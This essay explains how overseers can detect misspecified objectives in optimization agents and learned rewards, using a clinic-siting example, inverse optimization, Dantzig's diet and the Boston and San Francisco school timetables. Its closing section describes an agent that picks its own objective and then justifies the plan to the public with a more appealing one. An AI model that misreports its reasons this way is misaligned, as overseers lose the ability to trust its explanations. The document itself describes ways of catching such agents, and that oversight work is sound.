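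To find omissions like this, ORSMT needs the description's requirements in logical form. It can use a benchmark's reference if there is one. If there is only plain text, a language model proposes the requirements and a person has to review them. In an audit of 654 pairs of formulas and programs, ORSMT certified that 293 met all the translated requirements and found that 54 broke a stated one. Another 75 broke only symmetry rules, which references include by convention to choose among equivalent plans but descriptions would not normally mention. It left the remaining 232 undecided.

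Both the falsification tests and ORSMT's check for omissions therefore depend on how someone interprets the description. That interpretation is usually much shorter than the program. For the clinics, it consists of four costs, four forecasts, a spending limit, and a total to maximize. Someone at the health authority can check those ten items without knowing anything about optimization, and should do so before relying on the other checks.

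## Finding out whether the objective is the one people wanted

The authority could confirm all ten of those items and still get a plan it does not want. It asked for as many patient visits as possible, the agent wrote that objective, and the solver opened North and East. If the authority also cares about people who have no other clinic, its request left that out. Comparing the optimization model with the description can't reveal this misspecified objective, because the two agree.

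Such mistakes happen in practice. *AI bus route fail* (2023) discusses a school district that hired a company to plan its buses with the aim of reducing the number of routes. The software achieved this aim, cutting the routes from 730 to 600, but reports described the result as a transportation disaster. If the number of children stayed the same, each route would have to serve about 22% more of them on average, and the objective didn't limit how long a child might spend on the bus.

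### A procedure for overseers

An overseer can look for a misspecified objective in four steps:

1. Before reading the agent's explanation, list what ought to affect the decision and what ought not to.
2. Change each item on the list by a large amount, one at a time, and solve again.
3. Ask for the plans that nearly tied, and compare them on everything the authority has data about.
4. Find out what the plan would lose by doing something sensible instead, and question any loss that seems absurdly small or large.

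The list has to come first because an explanation about visits and budgets will make most readers think about visits and budgets.

Suppose the overseer's list includes the number of people with no other clinic. The overseer raises West's figure from 8 thousand to 80 thousand and solves again. The solver still opens North and East, and the best plan with a clinic in West still falls short by exactly 1 thousand visits. Since a tenfold increase in need had no effect, the optimization model does not include need.

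The second result matters more than the first. Suppose the objective included need but counted reaching a person with no other clinic as only a hundredth of a visit. The solver would again open North and East before and after the change. But the loss from requiring a clinic in West would fall from 0.94 thousand to 0.22 thousand, so the overseer could tell that need has some weight, though very little.

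The overseer can also use Step 2 to check whether the plan depends on things that should not matter. For example, an agent that rewards similarity to past decisions may choose a different plan if the overseer edits the record of what the authority did last time.

For step 3, the overseer adds a column that the solver never used:

| Plan | Visits (thousands) | People reached who have no other clinic (thousands) |
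|---|---|---|
| North + East | 17 | 5 |
| West + East | 16 | 11 |
| North + South | 15 | 6 |
| West + South | 14 | 12 |
| East + South | 12 | 7 |

West and East is better than North and South in both columns, and better than East and South too. That leaves three serious candidates. Choosing West and East over North and East would mean 1,000 fewer visits but reach 6,000 more people who have nowhere else to go. Many authorities would readily accept that trade and would want to know why the agent didn't.

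An absurdly large loss can also reveal a mistake in the objective. Suppose the agent counts each person with no other clinic as ten visits. The plan with clinics in West and South then scores 134, and the best plan with a clinic in North scores 75. Under this objective, opening a clinic in North is as bad as losing 59 thousand visits, almost twice what all four clinics together would bring. Nobody at the authority is likely to believe that, so the weight of ten is probably wrong.

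### Working back from a choice to an objective

Suppose the authority looks at the table and prefers West and East. The agent now needs an objective that would have led to this choice. Inverse optimization can supply one, because it looks for an objective that makes a given plan optimal. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) describes how the method can also look for constraints, and how the given decisions need only be nearly optimal under the objective and constraints it finds.

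Assume that the authority wants to maximize visits plus $w$ times the number of people reached who have no other clinic. The three candidates then score

$$\text{North + East: } 17+5w,\qquad \text{West + East: } 16+11w,\qquad \text{West + South: } 14+12w.$$

West and East scores at least as much as North and East if $w$ is at least 1/6, and at least as much as West and South if $w$ is at most 2. Since the authority chose West and East, the agent can infer that the authority values reaching one more such person at between a sixth of a visit and two visits.

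Only the ratio between the two weights matters, so the formula above can fix the weight of visits at 1. Counting each visit as 10 and each person as $10w$ would give the same ranking. *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference* (2026) states the general rule that multiplying all the weights by a positive number leaves the optimal solutions unchanged.

Every weight between 1/6 and 2 explains the choice equally well, and asking the same question again would not narrow the range. Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi (2026), in *Pooled Inverse Optimization*, prove this for linear programs. If a plan is the only optimal one, the objectives that make it optimal form a full-dimensional cone, so an objective inside the cone can change slightly in any direction and the plan stays optimal. Ten thousand observations of the same decision leave the cone exactly as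 wide as one does. Some methods report a single point near the middle of the cone, while Ahmadi and colleagues report the whole cone. An agent should also report the whole range, as in "You seem to value reaching such a person at between a sixth of a visit and two visits." It should not say "you value it at 1.08 visits", because the evidence doesn't favor the midpoint over any other value in the range.

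#### Questions that narrow the range

To learn more, the agent has to ask about a different problem, one in which two weights from the range would lead to different plans. For example:

| Question | Authority's answer | Possible weights |
|---|---|---|
| Which plan do you prefer with the present figures? | West + East | 1/6 to 2 |
| Which would you prefer with a budget of 9? | West + South | 3/7 to 2 |
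| With a budget of 10, which would you prefer if South's forecast were 6 thousand? | West + East | 3/7 to 1 |

With a budget of 9, the authority can't afford both West and East. North and East is the best plan for weights below 3/7, and West and South is the best for weights above it, so the second answer rules out weights below 3/7. In the third question, the higher forecast lowers the weight at which West and East ties with West and South from 2 to 1.

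The agent can stop asking questions before it knows the exact weight. If the budget rose to 11, North and West would be the best plan for every weight from 1/6 to 2, so the first answer would be enough to choose it. But if the budget were cut to 9, the first answer would leave two possible best plans, with no clinic in common.

#### When no weight fits

People often make decisions that are not optimal for any weights. Suppose the authority once faced these same figures and chose North and South. No positive weight makes that choice optimal, because choosing West and East would both bring more visits and reach more people who have no other clinic.

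A common response is to choose the weight at which the observed plan's score falls least short of the best score. Here that weight is 1/6, where the shortfall is about 1.83 thousand. But North and East ties for first place at that weight, so an agent that used it might open those clinics and reach fewer people who have no other clinic than the authority's own plan did. Kitaoka (2026), in *Outperformance Inverse Optimization*, calls this kind of weight a compromise weight, and looks instead for weights whose best plan beats the observed one on every measure. For the clinics, those are the weights between 1/6 and 2, where the best plan is West and East. Kitaoka also proves that if the weights succeed in every observed decision, their chance of failing in a new situation shrinks in proportion to the number of decisions observed.

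This approach assumes that the authority would welcome the improvement. The authority might have chosen North and South for a reason that the formula leaves out, such as that a nurse already lives in South. In that case the "better" plan is better only on the two measures the agent knows about.

The same caution applies to the most realistic test, *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization* (Dixit, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). It studied planners at the chemical company Dow, who decide how many batches of each product a plant makes before switching to the next. The constraints were known, but no one had written down the objective. The researchers drew up a list of possible aims from an interview with a planner, then inferred the weight of each from past production plans. Most planning software minimizes the cost of holding inventory, but the Dow planners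 turned out to care mainly about avoiding shortages and keeping production cycles consistent in length. When the researchers let the weights vary over time and between products, the predictions improved and the planners' priorities appeared to have shifted.

Interviews supported these findings. However, the method can only weigh listed aims, and the researchers left out some business-specific ones for confidentiality. If a planner cared about an unlisted aim, the method could give extra weight to a listed aim that tends to go with it.

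### Dantzig's diet

George Dantzig, who developed the simplex method in 1947, learned what an objective can leave out when he tried to follow a diet he had optimized by computer. He described this in a 1990 essay, which Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) quotes at length. In the early 1950s, his doctor told him to lose weight. Dantzig entered more than 500 foods into an IBM 701 computer, kept the total under 1,500 calories a day, and had the program maximize how full he would feel, which he measured as the weight of the food minus the weight of the water in it.

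Each evening or morning brought a new menu, most of it reasonable:

| Odd item on the menu | What had gone wrong | Dantzig's repair |
|---|---|---|
| 500 gallons of vinegar | The data gave its water content as zero | He decided that vinegar was not a food |
| 200 bouillon cubes a day | The nutritional requirements set no limit on salt | At most three cubes a day |
| Two pounds of bran a day | Nothing limited bran | An upper limit on bran |
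| Two pounds of blackstrap molasses a day | Nothing limited molasses | None: his wife, Anne, ended the experiment |

Anne took some ideas from the menus and put him on a diet of her own, and he lost 22 pounds.

Only the vinegar came from a wrong number. The limit on salt was missing because, as the doctor explained, most people have enough sense not to eat too much of it. Nobody would think to write that limit down for a human cook, so checking the program against its description would not have revealed that it was missing.

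The later menus are more instructive than the vinegar. Once Dantzig limited bran, the program replaced it with molasses, which has similar nutrients, and the rest of the menu barely changed. If each new limit only leads to an absurd amount of something else, an overseer should suspect the objective. Dantzig's objective used dry weight, which is a poor measure of how full a meal makes somebody feel and doesn't account for whether anyone could bear to eat it.

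The fourth step of the procedure would have caught the vinegar even on a menu too long to read. Five hundred gallons weigh roughly two tons, and because vinegar's water content was listed as zero, all of that weight counted as fullness. Limiting vinegar to a cupful is a sensible rule, yet it would have reduced Dantzig's score by an absurd amount, to nearly nothing.

A large loss can also measure what an objective leaves out, as an earlier version of the diet problem shows. In 1945 the economist George Stigler looked for the cheapest adequate diet that 77 foods could provide. Two years later, nine clerks with desk calculators spent about 120 working days finding the true optimum, which cost $39.69 a year, 24 cents less than Stigler's answer. The low-cost diets that professional dietitians recommended cost two or three times as much as Stigler's. The extra cost is a large loss under Stigler's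 objective, but it reflects the dietitians' allowance for taste, variety and custom, which the objective left out. Stigler knew this and did not recommend his diet.

### Boston's school timetable

Dantzig only had to satisfy himself, but when a decision affects many people, they may disagree about whether the objective was wrong or just led to a result that was bad for some of them.

In 2017 researchers at MIT designed new start times for Boston's public schools. Joichi Ito, who criticized the plan at the time, later wrote in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* that it aimed to let high school students start later, get young children home before dark, support special education, and make start times fairer, all without raising costs.

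The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019) reports that the plan would have changed 84% of start times. Previously, white students were the only group whose most common start time was the popular one between 8 and 9 a.m., which 39% of them had. Under the plan, about 54% of students in each major racial and ethnic group would have had it. But some families faced a move from 9:30 to 7:15, and parents with several children could have had to manage three bus schedules. More than 8,000 people signed a petition against the plan. The city abandoned it within weeks, giving up as much as $15 million in savings.

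One reading is that the objections came from the families who stood to lose from the new timetable. Ito had signed an opinion piece criticizing the city, then met the researchers, who showed him a photograph of the protest. Nearly everyone in it was white, although white families made up only about 15% of the district. He suspects the families who stood to gain were following the issue less closely. He also thinks people would have considered the new timetable an improvement overall if they had understood its aims.

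The other reading is that the objective was wrong. In Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools' Proposed Bell Times*, the Boston branch of the NAACP and two other organizations supported later starts for high schools but objected that, by their calculation, more than two-thirds of Black and Latino elementary students and almost 80% of Asian ones would start before 8 or after 9. (The figure of 54% differs because it covers students of all ages.) They also rejected the measure of fairness, because giving every group the same share of changes doesn't give every group the same burden. A school day that ends at 1:15 or 1:55 is harder on a parent in a low-wage job with fixed hours, who may also be unable to pay for afterschool care.

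I find the second reading stronger than the photograph makes it look, because a photograph of a protest doesn't show who would have been worse off. The organizations named a specific quantity missing from the objective, and they were speaking for people the plan was supposed to help. That doesn't establish what most of those families thought. Both readings can be true, since some opponents would surely have fought any timetable that took away a good start time.

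More solver runs could have made the dispute more precise. Ito reports that the researchers could have added constraints to prevent the most extreme cases, such as schools finishing at 1:30. The Regulatory Review suggests that a plan with more weight on stability might have won more support while giving up some fairness. The city could have measured that tradeoff by running the program with different limits on how far a start time may move and publishing how each limit affected the other aims. People would still have disagreed, but they would have had several timetables to compare.

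#### San Francisco's second attempt

Two of the Boston researchers, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, later worked this way in San Francisco and described the project with Zhen Lian in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*. They used a simpler estimate of bus costs, which cut the time to produce a timetable from 30 minutes in Boston to tens of seconds. Officials could then tick constraints in a spreadsheet and see the best options that remained, according to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue teaches. The researchers gave officials a few thousand good enough answers instead of the single best answer they had offered before, because the district's aims were, in the researchers' words, "not even well-defined, let alone prioritized".

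San Francisco changed the schedules of all 133 schools in 2021 and saves more than $5 million a year on buses. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) reports that most of the nearly 28,000 elementary school families and staff who answered a survey approved of the changes.

That is encouraging, but San Francisco also had advantages that Boston lacked. A state law requiring later starts had ruled out the old timetable, and the pandemic had already moved lessons online, so we can't tell how much of the approval was due to the tool. San Francisco's order of events is still worth copying. Georgia Tech's *Optimization Meets Participation*, which concerns school zones, points out that planners typically ask people for their preferences before showing them any feasible map. The clinic authority made the same mistake when it asked for the most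 visits before seeing what would have to be given up to gain the next 1,000.

### Rewards that nobody wrote down

Some agents have no written objective that an overseer could read. In *reinforcement learning*, a program receives a number called the *reward* after each step and learns by trial and error to make the total as large as possible. A good reward function is difficult to write by hand, so developers often train a neural network on examples of human behavior or judgments to produce the reward. The network can learn to reward the wrong things, and an overseer can't tell what it rewards by reading its weights.

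*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) proposes showing people pairs of behaviors that start from the same situation and then diverge, along with the average reward for each. If a car earns 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving toward the other lane, a reader can guess that the reward function penalizes swerving. The difference between the two rewards is the equivalent, for a learned reward function, of the cost of a foil.

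Most pairs are uninformative, so the researchers search for useful ones. They score each pair on six criteria: a large difference in reward, similar behavior, difference from earlier pairs, a start at an important moment, a realistic alternative, and brevity. One method adapts Monte Carlo tree search to look for the pair with the highest total score. A faster one makes the agent deviate a few times and then lets it continue as usual.

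They tested this on a small simulated building on fire, in which a player rescues seven people and fights the flames. First they learned a reward function from 1,000 expert demonstrations. Then they generated pairs, described each behavior with 46 features, such as the average distance from an object, and trained a second neural network on 800 pairs. This network stood in for a human reader and had to predict the rewards of behaviors it had not seen.

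The network learned the most from pairs from the tree search and much less from random pairs. The correlation between its predictions and the true rewards never exceeded 0.60, so the predictions accounted for at most 36% of the variation. The researchers attribute this partly to the learned reward function, which often gave different rewards to situations that looked alike. The weight on a large difference in reward had the strongest link with how much the network learned.

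No people took part, and the study covers one reward function in one environment. It also measures whether a reader can predict the rewards, not whether a reader would notice that they are wrong. Its emphasis on pairs with very different rewards could make such errors harder to notice. The clearest sign that the clinic objective leaves out need is that the result stays the same when need rises tenfold, and a search for large differences would tend to miss it. An overseer should therefore also ask for pairs that ought to earn different rewards but earn the same.

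### When people picture the problem differently

People may also choose a bad objective because they are mistaken about what it will lead to. Suppose the authority believes that a clinic in West costs 5. Maximizing visits would then mean opening clinics in North and West, which would provide 19 thousand visits at a total cost of exactly 10. The authority asks for the most visits and assumes that West will get a clinic. But a clinic in West actually costs 6, so the solver opens clinics in North and East instead.

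In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) define misspecification in terms of a person's expectations about what an agent should bring about or avoid. The person picks a reward function that would satisfy these expectations in the world as they picture it. The reward function is *misspecified* if, in the actual world, at least one optimal way of behaving breaks at least one expectation.

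On this definition, there may be no correct reward function to find. Mechergui and Sreedharan give the example of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. If a supervisor mistakes one switch for the other, no reward function can both look right to the supervisor and make the agent press the correct switch. The expectation, "end up in the safe state", doesn't depend on which switch is which, so they argue that an agent should try to recover the expectations rather than a "true" reward.

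Their method does this for two kinds of expectation, states that the agent must reach and states that it must avoid:

1. Work out the optimal behavior in the world as the person pictures it.
2. Treat every state that all optimal behavior visits as a possible goal, and every state that no optimal behavior visits as possibly forbidden.
3. Look for behavior in the real world that respects all of these.
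4. If there is none, ask the person about the states that cause the conflict, drop the ones that don't matter, and try again.

In the clinic example, the authority's understanding of the problem implies opening North and West and keeping East and South closed. The real budget doesn't allow that plan, so the agent has to ask which of the four sites the authority cares about. If the answer is "only West", the agent can look for the best plan with a clinic there, which is to open West and East.

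Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on five kinds of small grid in which a robot must reach a goal and avoid certain squares. The person's beliefs about the grid were slightly wrong, for instance about where the obstacles were. On average, the method asked between 1.4 and 14.25 questions, depending on the type and size of the grid, and took less than four minutes. Another method that also asks questions solved none of the problems within half an hour. A simplified version of a third method, which infers a reward without asking questions, was much faster but violated between 0.9 and 6 of the person's expectations on average.

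The new method never breaks an expectation, but this guarantee depends on favorable assumptions. The program was given an exact model of how the person pictured the grid, and a simulated person answered every question correctly. An agent planning clinics would not be told that the authority had West's cost wrong. It could find out by asking the authority to predict the plan before showing it. If the authority answered "North and West, I suppose," that would reveal both its expectation and its mistaken belief.

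### Where these checks fall short

An overseer finds only the omissions that somebody thinks to look for. The clinic table has a column for need but none for travel times or the supply of nurses, so changing its numbers would not reveal that the plan puts two clinics where no nurse wants to work. Dantzig learned about salt by tasting brine, and Boston's officials learned about fixed working hours from the organizations that opposed their plan. Showing a plan to the people it affects before carrying it out is probably the best way to find omissions the overseer hasn't thought of.

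Past decisions are also weaker evidence of an agent's objective than they seem. An agent that maximizes visits alone and one that adds a tenth of a visit for each person reached who has no other clinic choose the same plan at every budget from 9 to 15. An overseer could not tell from even a long record of these sensible decisions which agent made them. If West's need is raised to 80 thousand, only the second agent opens West and East. This is a reason to change the data deliberately instead of waiting for events to change it.

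A surprising plan may be a good one. When the budget rises from 10 to 11, the solver closes East. This is correct given the aim of maximizing visits, since keeping North and East would lose 2 thousand visits, but an overseer could easily take it for an error. Before changing the objective, the overseer should trace the surprise to a particular number or rule and check whether it is correct. If the data are right and the overseer can't name anything that the objective leaves out, the plan may be worth keeping. An overseer who adds a constraint whenever a plan looks odd will end up with the plan they would have drawn up by hand and learn nothing from the solver.

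The hardest case is an agent that chose the objective itself, as agents did in about a quarter of the consulting tasks in *OR-License*. Since many objectives lead to the same plan, such an agent can justify the plan afterwards with whichever objective is most appealing. The agent that chose West and East, for example, did so because its objective rewarded similarity to an earlier decision. It could truthfully tell the public that the plan is the best one if reaching a person with no other clinic is worth half a visit, even though that isn't why it chose the plan.

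The saved optimization model shows that need was not the reason for the plan. If it had been, reducing West's need to zero would make the solver switch to North and East, but the model contains no figures for need, so the plan stays the same. It also helps to have the agent record its objective, with a reason for each weight, before the solver runs, when nobody knows which clinics it will favor.
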